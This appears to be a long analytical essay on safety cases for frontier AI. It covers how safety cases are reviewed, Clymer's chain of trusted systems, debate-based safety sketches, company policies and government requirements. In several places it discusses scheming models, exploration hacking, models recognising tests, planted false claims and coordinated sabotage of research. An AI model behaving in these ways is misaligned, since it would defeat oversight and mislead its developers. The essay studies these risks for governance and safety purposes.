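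But everyone who uses a template inherits its mistakes. Suppose reviewers miss a fatal flaw in one argument out of 20. If ten developers write their own arguments, there is a 40% chance that at least one flawed case gets through, though probably no more than two would. If all ten use the same template, the chance falls to 5%, but the flaw would then be in all ten cases. Even a sound template may not suit a new setting, as RobotCorp's team found when it tried to reuse an argument that depended on oversight inside Google.

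A second way to reduce review work is to write one safety case for a whole family of models. Reactor designers already do something like this. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026) reports plans for a British fleet of 80-megawatt reactors totaling up to 6 gigawatts. One design assessment could therefore serve up to 75 reactors, which makes a long review much easier to justify.

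Models in the same family differ more than reactors of the same design. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold for each critical capability level, its term for a level of ability that could pose a severe risk. If a model does not reach the alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests will not reach the critical level. The outside reviewers object that situational awareness, and some of the abilities behind stealth, also make a product more useful. So the developer is working to add abilities that the safety case depends on the model lacking. The reviewers want the case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. Another protection would be a rule like the Australian one, which requires an operator to submit a revised case when a series of modifications adds up to a significant change in risk. Without such a rule, eight updates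 that each raise a model's hacking score by 3% could together raise it by 27% without triggering a review.

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a third approach, which borrows from self-driving cars. The developer links claims in the case to indicators it can monitor, and software helps revise the case when those indicators change. For example, the claim that a model cannot complete a simulated network attack might depend on a test that the developer repeats whenever a new tool appears. If the score exceeds a set limit, the software marks that claim and the claims that depend on it as doubtful. Reviewers can then concentrate on one branch of the argument, much as NOPSEMA can let an operator revise only part of a safety case.

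This approach would suit frontier AI better than renewal at fixed intervals, such as the five years that apply offshore. But it works only for changes that someone thought to measure, and an indicator can improve while behaviour gets worse, as in Google's training run. Reviewers might also start to dismiss real alarms if too many are false. With 200 indicators checked weekly and a 1% false alarm rate, they would receive about 100 false alarms a year. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to influence the design, which monitoring after release would not fully achieve.

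The fourth way is to use AI to draft and check safety cases. A language model could check a long case in minutes for contradictions, missing evidence and sums that do not add up, as when RobotCorp exceeded its risk allowance. This would probably save the most time of the four. But people could also use AI to produce a convincing argument that no person has understood, and an AI checker may miss the same problems as the AI that wrote the draft.

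People could check samples of the AI's work, which can reveal careless drafting but often misses rare errors. Suppose a case contains 1,000 claims, of which five are false. A reviewer who checks 100 at random has a 41% chance of finding at least one false claim, and would have to check about 450 for a 95% chance. If only one claim is false, perhaps because a model planted it, a sample of 100 would probably miss it, and the reviewer would have to check 950 for a 95% chance of finding it.

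### When the model knows more than its assessors

More time does not help a reviewer who cannot follow the argument. Reviewers face three difficulties if a model is more capable than they are.

Reviewers may be unable to judge a superhuman system's work. Clymer and colleagues imagine an AI system that automates safety research and produces a thousand pages of dense technical material. People cannot check all of it, so they have to assume that a system that behaved well on tasks they could check will do the same on tasks they cannot. No program can verify that a safety case has left nothing out, although computers can verify mathematical proofs that nobody understands.

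The model may also get around the safeguards in ways that the assessors' red team did not anticipate. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* predicts that control will become infeasible once systems are capable enough.

Assessors may be unable to trust how a model behaves in tests. Some models already recognise tests without saying so. A more capable model could be better at working out what its assessors want to see, and at hiding that it has done so.

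If developers ask other AI systems to do the judging, somebody still has to train those systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in the comments on Joshua Clymer's essay *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*. He imagines a foundation that wrongly believes human-level AI is decades away. Whenever it runs an essay contest about its own mistakes, its judges give the prize to someone who says that AI is even less dangerous than the foundation thinks. An AI trained on those judges' verdicts would learn to be reassuring. Yudkowsky argues more generally that training can produce good answers only where someone can recognise them, and that otherwise the AI learns to exploit the judges' errors.

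### A chain of trusted systems

Clymer's answer is to make the jump in small steps. People would establish trust in a system they can still assess. That system would help build and assess a slightly more capable one, which would do the same for its own successor. In outline, the argument runs:

1. The first system behaved safely on the tasks that people tested.
2. Safe behaviour carries over to similar tasks, unless something is deliberately making the tests misleading.
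3. Nothing is doing so. The system is not pretending to be safe, and no outsider has taken control of it.
4. The similar tasks include building the next system and judging whether to trust it.
5. Each system in the chain vouches for the next.
6. Therefore people can trust the last system, even if they cannot assess it themselves.

Developers can check the first premise by testing. The second needs a better science of how behaviour generalises, but it is plausible when the steps are small. The third is the hardest, and Clymer agrees that preventing the early systems from faking good behaviour is most of the problem. The fourth is also doubtful, because judging a successor is the kind of open-ended work that is hard to test. Redwood Research makes a similar point about making later handovers go well.

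Clymer asks only that the AI systems be at least as trustworthy as the researchers they replace. This comparison makes the premises easier to defend, but it would not satisfy a regulator, who also has to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

Small doubts about each step also accumulate. If each handover succeeds with probability r and the errors are independent, a chain of n handovers succeeds with probability rⁿ:

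0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 and 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

To be 95% confident in a chain of ten handovers, people would need about 99.5% confidence in each. They also have to trust the first system. If they were 90% confident in that system and 90% confident in the chain, their overall confidence would be 81%.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, and the dependence could help or hurt.

| How the errors behave | Chance that ten handovers all succeed |
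|---|---|
| Each handover fails 1% of the time, independently | 90% |
| Later systems repair half of those failures before they do harm | 95% |
| The chance of failure grows from 1% at the first handover to 10% at the tenth | 57% |
| One hidden flaw, with a 1% chance of being present, ruins every handover | 99% |

Clymer hopes for the repairs in the second row. Systems that are still mostly sound would notice that their successors had drifted and correct them. He compares a trustworthy system to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small push. Redwood Research calls a similar idea the "Basin of Good Deference". It is fairly confident that something like this exists, but says it is unclear how easily developers could get a system into it.

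The third row describes the opposite process, in which a slightly flawed system approves a worse one and each new system is harder to judge. Nobody has measured which process is stronger. The last row gives the highest figure, but it is not reassuring because no system in the chain could notice the flaw if it were present. Clymer therefore wants a diverse population of AI systems that go wrong in different circumstances. If the systems were identical copies, one persuasive but mistaken idea could spread to all of them.

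The formula also doesn't represent how one failure affects the chance of another. Clymer and colleagues discuss systems working side by side, where a developer that catches one attempt to cause harm will tighten its controls against the next, but an attempt that nobody catches may teach the systems how to succeed later. Handovers probably work the same way, so the outcome depends on whether people or trusted systems catch the first failure.

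Clymer thinks an argument of this kind could justify more than 90% confidence that a superintelligent system is safe, and perhaps more than 95% if developers had a couple of years for careful research. He does not think it could soon provide as much assurance as the stakes require, and he did not expect companies to be able to offer high assurance about vastly superhuman AI for at least five years. An argument that justifies only 90% confidence cannot show that the risk of catastrophe is below 0.1%, the example limit he and his colleagues gave in 2024.

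Others are more doubtful. Yudkowsky compares the chain to a government in which very unintelligent people control slightly cleverer people, who control even cleverer people. Clymer replies that the people at the start would have to trust the systems at the end rather than control them. Yudkowsky also expects the chain to fail at its first link, because he thinks a system able to do the required research would already be dangerous. Another commenter objects that combining safe parts does not generally produce a safe whole.

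Commenters also disagree about what to do when a test reveals scheming. Training the model until it passes may only teach it to hide the scheming. One commenter suggests discarding the model and training another by a different method, so that the test selects among models without shaping them. If half of all training runs produce a schemer, and the test catches 90% of schemers without ever failing an honest model, about 9% of the models that pass will be schemers. If 95% of runs produce schemers, that figure rises to about 66%. Selection is better than training against the test, but its value depends on how common scheming is, which nobody knows. Even 9% is far too high for a chain that needs 99% reliability at every handover.

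Redwood Research guesses that AI systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks after a good start, with perhaps a month's lead over rival projects. But this guess assumes that the first systems are not scheming, and it warns that deferring to AI in a rush would carry huge risks. It also says that AI systems that do research about as well as the best human experts might work more than 30 times as fast. At that speed, they could do more than seven years' worth of work during a 90-day review, so people would fall behind even if they could understand everything the systems produced. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that companies will write high-assurance safety cases if such systems arrive soon.

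### Training systems to expose each other's errors

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to help people judge work they could not check unaided. Two AI systems debate a question, a human or a model imitating one decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that the truth is easier to defend than a lie when an equally capable opponent is looking for mistakes. The debaters narrow the dispute to smaller and smaller points, and the judge rules only on the last one. That single line of argument can still be evidence about the original question, just as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening was better.

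The sketch concerns an AI research agent inside a company. The agent works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, does what would take people one to two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. To show that the agent cannot sabotage the research, for example by faking results, the developer has to defend four claims:

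1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When they play that well, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the share of errors below a stated limit, ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim fails if a model deliberately avoids a winning strategy so that training does not reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. One proposed check is to keep one debater fixed while training its opponent further. If the fixed debater's score hardly falls, that is some evidence it had not been avoiding winning strategies. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to get a robust guarantee, and they call this a major gap.

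The second claim could fail because of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find with realistic computing power. Buhl and colleagues favour a version of debate in which one system breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other gives each a probability. They are optimistic that this makes obfuscation a losing strategy, provided that small changes in the probabilities do not change the answer. The second claim also depends on the judges. Their random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but a consistent bias will not, and the systems can learn to exploit it. Debate therefore reduces Yudkowsky's problem without removing it, because people have to judge only small questions but still have to judge them well.

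The third claim is easier to defend, since the company keeps debating the agent's actions and retraining it. This works only where early mistakes do little damage, because retraining can't undo a catastrophe.

The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run and would need ten bad ones to sabotage the research. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad, the agent will reach ten in about one run in nine million. If the chance is 1%, it will reach ten in more than half of its runs. A modest change in ε can therefore determine whether the agent is safe.

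A scheming agent would choose when to make its errors. If 1,000 runs involve a million actions in total, an error rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 bad actions, and the agent could take ten in each of 100 runs without exceeding that rate. The developer therefore needs to limit errors in each run as well as the average across runs. Buhl and colleagues cautiously treat every error as the worst one possible, but they accept that their argument fails if the agent can coordinate its errors across runs.

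Experiments offer limited support for debate. Debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but it has not shown the same benefit when that gap was small or absent. This matters because a person assessing a superhuman system may have all the relevant documents and still be unable to understand them. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques, but they think better techniques could make it much stronger.

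Debate might support the first link in Clymer's chain by showing that an early system does honest research. But the sketch by Buhl and colleagues covers settings that can tolerate a few errors, and a single wrong decision to trust a successor could be disastrous. They would put an important output through several debates and use it only if it passed every one. The same models would take part in each debate, however, so an output with a flaw that none of them could recognise would pass them all.

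## What companies and governments have done since 2023

While researchers were outlining safety cases, companies had to decide what to promise, and governments had to decide what to require. A company can endorse safety cases, promise to write one, publish something similar, or let one decide whether it releases a model. Promises require little of a company until a model is dangerous enough to trigger them, so a company may make many commitments before a safety case changes what it does.

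### Anthropic: from a promise to a report

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) says the company promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *responsible scaling policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the idea with the evaluation group METR, says one of the original goals was to make developers work urgently on safeguards.

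In 2024, AISI welcomed the inclusion of "affirmative cases" in Anthropic's plans for more capable models. Anthropic (2026) explained on 10 February that it now had to write an affirmative case once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In it, the company would identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

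Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry. The recommendations still call for something close to a safety case. If a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but no longer commits to following all the recommendations on its own. The duty to write an affirmative case therefore seems to have lapsed before any model triggered it.

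Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would determine the pace of development. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic has replaced its old promise with a risk report, published every three to six months. In each report, the company must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must also approve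 the report.

A safety case fails if the remaining risk is above the limit, but Anthropic can release a model whose risk report describes a high risk if it considers the benefits large enough. Outside review is required only if the Trust asks for it or if the published report on a model that can automate AI research leaves out important information. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot veto a release.

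Anthropic has also made some promises that depend on its competitors. It intends to follow its own recommendations to the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay development and deployment as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. These promises therefore apply when delay would hurt the company least, and they do not bind it in a close race with less careful competitors, when a rushed decision is more likely.

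GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls Anthropic's risk reports valuable for transparency, though they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it will not keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. Under the new policy, outsiders learn more about Anthropic's models but have less assurance that the company will hold back a dangerous one.

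### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind, by contrast, has expanded its commitments on safety cases. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, listed a "safety case with red team validation" as one level of protection, as AISI noted. In the February 2025 version, the company promised a safety case for any model that reached a critical capability level, and required approval from an internal governance body before general release. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Of the three companies, Google DeepMind has most clearly promised to let a safety case decide a release, although it chooses its own reviewers.

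OpenAI came to the idea of safety cases later. OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its Preparedness Framework a living document for tracking, evaluating, forecasting and protecting against catastrophic risks. The company promised to release only models it rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards. The April 2025 version introduced Safeguards Reports, which resemble the reports Anthropic was then using. OpenAI also wanted the "Safeguards case" to hold up against any ability or tendency of the model to undermine its safeguards, for example by deceiving people or planting flaws in the code. An internal advisory group recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice.

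OpenAI makes a stronger promise in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. It promises to document why the serious risks from a model are acceptable and to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. If the remaining risk is too high, it will not deploy the model without further safeguards. The framework also covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework. Its threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, compared with thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, in the older document.

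OpenAI wrote the new framework to comply with California law and the European Union's code of practice, so regulation seems to have led the company to make a commitment it had not made in the same terms before. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for safety cases in training was more ambitious, but it described full safety cases as a goal.

In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared standards. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes the principles that these limits should evolve and that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Downes dismisses this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. A developer could pass every threshold in turn,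 but any safety case permits a system once the argument is good enough. The proposal's value therefore depends on who judges the demonstration and whether they can refuse.

According to Downes, OpenAI refers to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It seems inadequate as the only measure, because it would not reflect gains from better software around the same weights, such as GPT-6 Astra's gains with a different memory system.

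The table compares the three companies' positions.

| | Endorsement | Promise | Who decides on a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Recommends a "strong argument" for safety to the whole industry | Regular risk reports; a strong argument only under conditions that depend on competitors | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | Since 2024 | A safety case at critical capability levels | Internal governance body |
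| OpenAI | Calls safety cases a "north star" | A written justification that the risk is acceptable | Company leaders, with oversight by a board committee |

METR found that three developers all said in their early policies that they intended to explore oversight by boards or outsiders. Anthropic has since gone somewhat further. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. These evaluators should be able to notice omissions in a written argument that readers of the published version often can't.

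### What companies have published

Companies have published several documents about real models that contain at least part of a safety case.

- Google DeepMind's 2025 scheming case argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned.
- OpenAI's worst-case tests, also from 2025, supported the claim that gpt-oss stayed below the "High" capability level even after hostile training.
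- Anthropic's sabotage reports on Claude Opus 4, a pilot from October 2025, and on Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.
- Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers several threats and concentrates on two models, Claude Mythos 5 and one that it calls "Model 2".

The August report has the most complete structure of the four. To address the threat that a misaligned model does serious damage in a high-stakes setting, Anthropic defends eight numbered claims, which fit the usual kinds of safety argument fairly well.

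| Claims | What Anthropic argues | Kind of argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Inability |
| 2 to 4 | Known misalignment does little expected harm, and severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely or does little expected harm | Trustworthiness |
| 5 and 6 | Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model was misaligned | Control |
| 7 | The analysis of threats is sufficient | Completeness claim |
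| 8 | The risk that somebody deliberately made a model misaligned is low | Separate cause of harm |

Stating the completeness claim lets reviewers challenge it, which is an improvement on Google DeepMind's case. Anthropic also lists four limitations that would count as defeaters. The models may have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale, they may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

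The third limitation could matter a great deal to Claim 3, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an examination of how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. If the other evidence leaves a 10% chance of such misalignment, and the tests would detect it 80% of the time without ever raising a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. If the tests would detect it only 20% of the time because the model often recognises that it is being tested, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%. Claim 6, that safeguards would prevent the resulting catastrophe, is rated only "somewhat likely". If that means 60%, the chance of misalignment that the safeguards do not contain is about 1% with the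 better tests and 3% with the worse ones.

These numbers are invented, but there is evidence for doubting the tests. In September, Anthropic concluded that its models' intrusions into real organisations had involved more severe misalignment than its pre-release tests had revealed. This is a reason to put less weight on the tests in Claim 3, although recklessness in pursuing a task differs from having a hidden goal. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR has questioned the risk report's methodology.

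Anthropic also includes Claude's review of the assessment. This may catch errors with little effort, but it can add little support to the claim that Claude is trustworthy, because a misaligned model would have reason to approve the argument.

### What governments require

Governments have mostly required companies to disclose what they do. A law can make a developer describe its tests without requiring it to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

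| Measure | What developers have to do | Argument or disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a safety framework with limits on severe risk | Disclosure, with a promise to stay within the limits |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Send the AI Office a report on each covered model | Argument that the risk is acceptable |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and summaries of risk assessments, and report serious incidents | Disclosure |
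| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Publish a framework and, from 2028, undergo yearly independent audits | Disclosure that auditors check |

Companies that signed the voluntary Seoul commitments promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. They did not have to write a safety case to show that they had kept this promise, although Buhl and colleagues at AISI proposed using one for that purpose. By then, developers had published more than 11 frameworks. Anthropic's 2026 policy is in tension with the Seoul promise because the company now reserves the right to proceed when a model's benefits seem to justify a high risk.

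AISI set out to become a centre for safety case research, and by 2024 had started work with two frontier developers and several research groups, including Redwood Research and Apollo Research. It planned to write safety case sketches, advise companies and look for flaws in other people's arguments. The programme has produced much of the literature on the subject, including the inability template and the debate sketch. But AISI is a research body and cannot require a company to submit a safety case or act on its criticism, so Britain has developed much of the method but has not used it to regulate companies.

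The EU code comes closest to requiring a safety case. A company that signs it must justify in detail why the serious risks from its model are acceptable, including its safety margins, and say what would make the justification fail. Signing is voluntary, and a developer can comply with the AI Act in other ways. Unlike the operator of a nuclear plant, a developer does not have to wait for approval before releasing a model. However, since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market, so a weak justification could have consequences after release.

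The main duties in the American state laws apply to developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more. Lawfare reports that startups argue the laws still burden them. None of the three laws sets a risk limit that a model must meet before release.

California's law may still do more than require disclosure, because it allows the state to fine a large developer that does not follow its own published framework. In its framework under that law, OpenAI promises to justify the remaining risk. On a plain reading, California could therefore fine OpenAI up to $1 million per violation for deploying a covered model without that justification. The same rule gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer that promises only to describe its tests can be fined only for failing to describe them. Anthropic covers its compliance with laws such as SB 53 in documents separate from its Responsible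 Scaling Policy, so the promises in that policy may not be enforceable in this way.

The American federal government has no equivalent law, but the companies are asking for one. Lehane wants mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, June 2026) proposes that developers test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they have reduced them, publish the results and answer to an agency with authority to act. Amodei has since outlined legislation that would combine risk assessments with audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development. Such a law would require more than disclosure, provided that the agency could reject inadequate evidence that a developer had reduced the risks.

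International scientific reports carry even less weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises evidence for policymakers, and the Singapore Consensus of 2025 sets out shared research priorities. Both can spread the idea of safety cases and direct research towards its gaps, but neither requires developers to write one.

### What has changed a release

The clearest effects so far have come from failed inability arguments, where a developer could not show that its model was too weak to cause a particular harm. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI says it has likewise treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not show otherwise, even without direct evidence that they had. Both companies bore the burden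 of proof, as a developer should in a safety case, and they released the models with added protections.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4.6 had less visible effect. The company wrote the sabotage report when it found it hard to rule out that the model had reached the threshold for automating AI research. It released the model on 5 February and published the report on 10 February, so outsiders could not challenge the argument before the release. This problem may recur because risk reports can come out up to six months apart, and at its earlier pace the company could release two new models in that time. Anthropic promises a separate analysis for any public model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. That covers the most important releases but leaves the company to judge what counts as significant.

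Companies have also held models back for broader reasons. Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview only with selected defenders because of its hacking ability. OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026 after the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs of Astra's hacking ability. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). These decisions show that companies will sometimes give up revenue or time for safety. But they are weak evidence that written safety cases are having an effect, because incidents, dangerous capabilities and the pace of development are enough to explain them.

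It is much harder to establish whether a reviewer has ever refused a release because a safety case failed. Google DeepMind's governance body and OpenAI's advisory group work in private, and a developer that repairs a weak argument before release has little reason to mention the earlier draft. Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to review certain decisions to start using a model internally, but it has no matching requirement for models the company decided to hold back. Publishing the number of refusals, with a brief reason for each, would let outsiders see whether the reviews ever stop a release, and it would help attackers far less than a full list of unresolved defeaters.

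## Objections that safety cases mislead, and the proposed alternatives

Without a record of refused releases, outsiders can't tell whether a published safety case affected a release decision. Some critics go further and argue that a safety case can leave people worse informed than having none. They object that no result can count against its claims, that its writers look for favourable evidence, that it is written after executives have made their decision, and that the regulator reading it depends on the developer's own experts.

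### Claims that no result can refute

Suppose a developer claims that its model "is unlikely to cause severe harm under appropriate oversight". If the model then causes harm, the developer can say that the harm was not severe, that the oversight was not appropriate, or that the harm was unlikely but happened anyway.

A safety claim that includes a probability can still be hard to test. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident that the chance of a catastrophe over three months is 1 in 10,000, and thinks that otherwise it is 1 in 10. Three months without a catastrophe would raise the reviewer's confidence only to about 91%. A catastrophe would lower it to about 1%, but only after the harm has occurred. The developer therefore has to name less harmful observations that would count against the claim.

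Hawkins uses the example of an insulin pump to show how to do this. After writing each level of the argument, the developers list challenges to it, for example that the hazard log may be incomplete or that patients may not follow the user's guide. They can rebut a challenge, change the pump or the argument, give further grounds for confidence, or arrange checks for when the pump is in use. Tests show that nobody can tamper with the pump, which rebuts one challenge. Experience with earlier pumps reveals a risk of allergic reactions that was not in the log, so the developers add a new claim to the case. Hawkins wants them to keep a record of the challenges they have answered, so that readers can see what they considered.

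An AI developer could also state when it will withdraw its safety case. For example, it could promise to restrict access within 24 hours if an outside team gets the model to complete any of ten named hacking tasks. This answers the objection only if the developer cannot relax the condition later. Anthropic's duty to write an affirmative case seems to have lapsed before any model triggered it, so a withdrawal condition should bind the developer for as long as the model is in use.

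### Authors who have to argue for safety

If a model passes 10 of 20 safety tests, an author can describe only the 10 successes without writing anything false. Nancy Leveson, an MIT safety engineer and the best-known critic of safety cases, thinks the method encourages this. Hawkins lists confirmation bias first among the problems she has identified, meaning the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one already holds and to neglect the rest. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that writing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. Habli and colleagues reject some criticisms of safety cases as resting on false premises but find this one credible.

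Leveson prefers to have engineers follow a set process. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for an underground railway, objected that developers provide the evidence under every kind of regulation, so the same bias can arise in any of them. He also wrote that a neat record of a review is often weak evidence that the review was any good. Leveson answered that engineers who have to follow a set process don't choose which information to give the regulator, so they can't leave out the bad news. A set process does have the advantage of stopping developers from skipping required tests, but nobody yet knows which tests would be enough for a frontier model.

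Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research applies the objection to AI in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He expects that having to argue for a model's safety would distort researchers' thinking, especially if the company would release the model anyway and wanted the document to make it look good. A reader of Redwood Research's blog doubted that calling the document a risk report would make its authors much more willing to discuss extreme dangers. Haddon-Cave had proposed a new name, "Risk Cases", after the loss of the Nimrod. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected that idea. They reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development, and that his criticism applies to how AI researchers have used the method.

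Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on the four kinds of argument, has had a better experience. He expects safety cases to be valuable mostly because they clarify researchers' thinking. Working on them made him consider how a failure too rare to appear in tests might spread from one copy of a model to the others. Clymer and Greenblatt may be describing different tasks. Researchers checking whether an argument holds have a reason to look for gaps, but having to persuade a reader before a release date gives them a reason to hide those gaps.

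The usual remedy is independent review. Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster, responds to Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He argues that Britain and Australia rely on rigorous challenge by the regulator precisely because of confirmation bias, and that Leveson pays too little attention to the regulator's role. He adds that prescriptive rules have a similar weakness, since they imply that companies will be safe if they follow them.

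A stronger remedy is a counter-case, in which a second team argues that the system is not safe. OpenAI's dissent reports come close to this. In the example of the 20 tests, the second team would describe the ten failures. It would need direct access to the model and the full test records, because otherwise it would see only the evidence the first team selected. A contributor to another mailing-list thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, points out that a faulty argument for safety does not prove that a system is unsafe. But a fault may be enough to stop a release, because the developer has the burden of proof.

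### Documents that follow the decision

Even an honest and well-reviewed safety case has no effect on a release if executives have already decided to go ahead. Critics call such a document performative. The MIT Energy Initiative describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safe. Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* reports that offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, and that very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one.

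Defenders reply that these are failures of practice. In his review, Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case a paperwork exercise that missed the key dangers, but he also concluded that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have saved the aircraft. This is a fair defence of the method in principle, but it is less reassuring to regulators, because a method that works only when companies apply it carefully may fail at the companies where it is most needed.

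Some evidence suggests that safety cases change what companies do. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's offshore regulations had improved the way companies identify and control hazards. Some companies were examining their operations in such a structured way for the first time. Others questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. The review covered perceived benefits, so it provides little evidence about accident rates.

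A reviewer can test whether a company writes safety cases for show by asking for a dated record of what each one changed, such as a design, a release date or a restriction on users. If the last ten changed nothing, either the company's original plans were right every time or its safety cases are for show.

### Regulators who need the developer's help

A regulator with few experts has to ask the developer which tests matter and what the results mean. Over time it may come to see the risks as the developer does, which is one form of regulatory capture. Leveson doubted that the United States could find enough regulators able to evaluate whatever argument a company chose to make, or that the government would pay for them. She also wrote that some American companies wanted safety cases to get around rigorous procedures. She based this claim on conversations with government employees, company lawyers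 and engineers who had contacted her.

Wilkinson describes the opposite experience in Britain, where complying was neither cheap nor easy and the demand for safety cases came from Lord Cullen's inquiry. The two accounts are compatible, because writing a safety case may save a company work if it replaces detailed rules but adds work if the company must still follow them.

Safety cases also leave the regulator more discretion. The AI researcher Richard Ngo contrasts a law that lists what a developer must do with one that accepts any safety case that satisfies the regulator. Under the second, a government could more easily press its regulator to find a reason to approve a model in the national interest. This discretion can hurt companies too. Hazards Forum complains that different inspectors reach different conclusions about the same installation.

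Part of the answer is to combine safety cases with specific rules that the regulator cannot waive, as Lord Cullen recommended and as Britain and Australia do. A regulator could also publish its reasons for accepting a case and let outside experts challenge them. The regulator would still need skilled staff. Wilkinson thought regulators in Britain and Australia had somewhat higher status and pay than those in the United States. An AI regulator would have to compete for staff with the companies it regulates, so it is likely to remain partly dependent on them.

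### Whether a company would stop

Greenblatt doubts safety cases mainly because he thinks companies would probably go ahead without them. In 2025 he considered AI systems that outperform the best human experts at virtually all work a person can do remotely. For these systems, he thinks a company would need a high-assurance safety case, one showing that its activities have less than roughly a 0.25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the company's lifetime. If companies build such systems within four years, he gives them less than a 20% chance of successfully making this case.

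1. The company would have to protect the model's weights against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Greenblatt thinks that no company is likely to manage this in four years, particularly without crippling its productivity.
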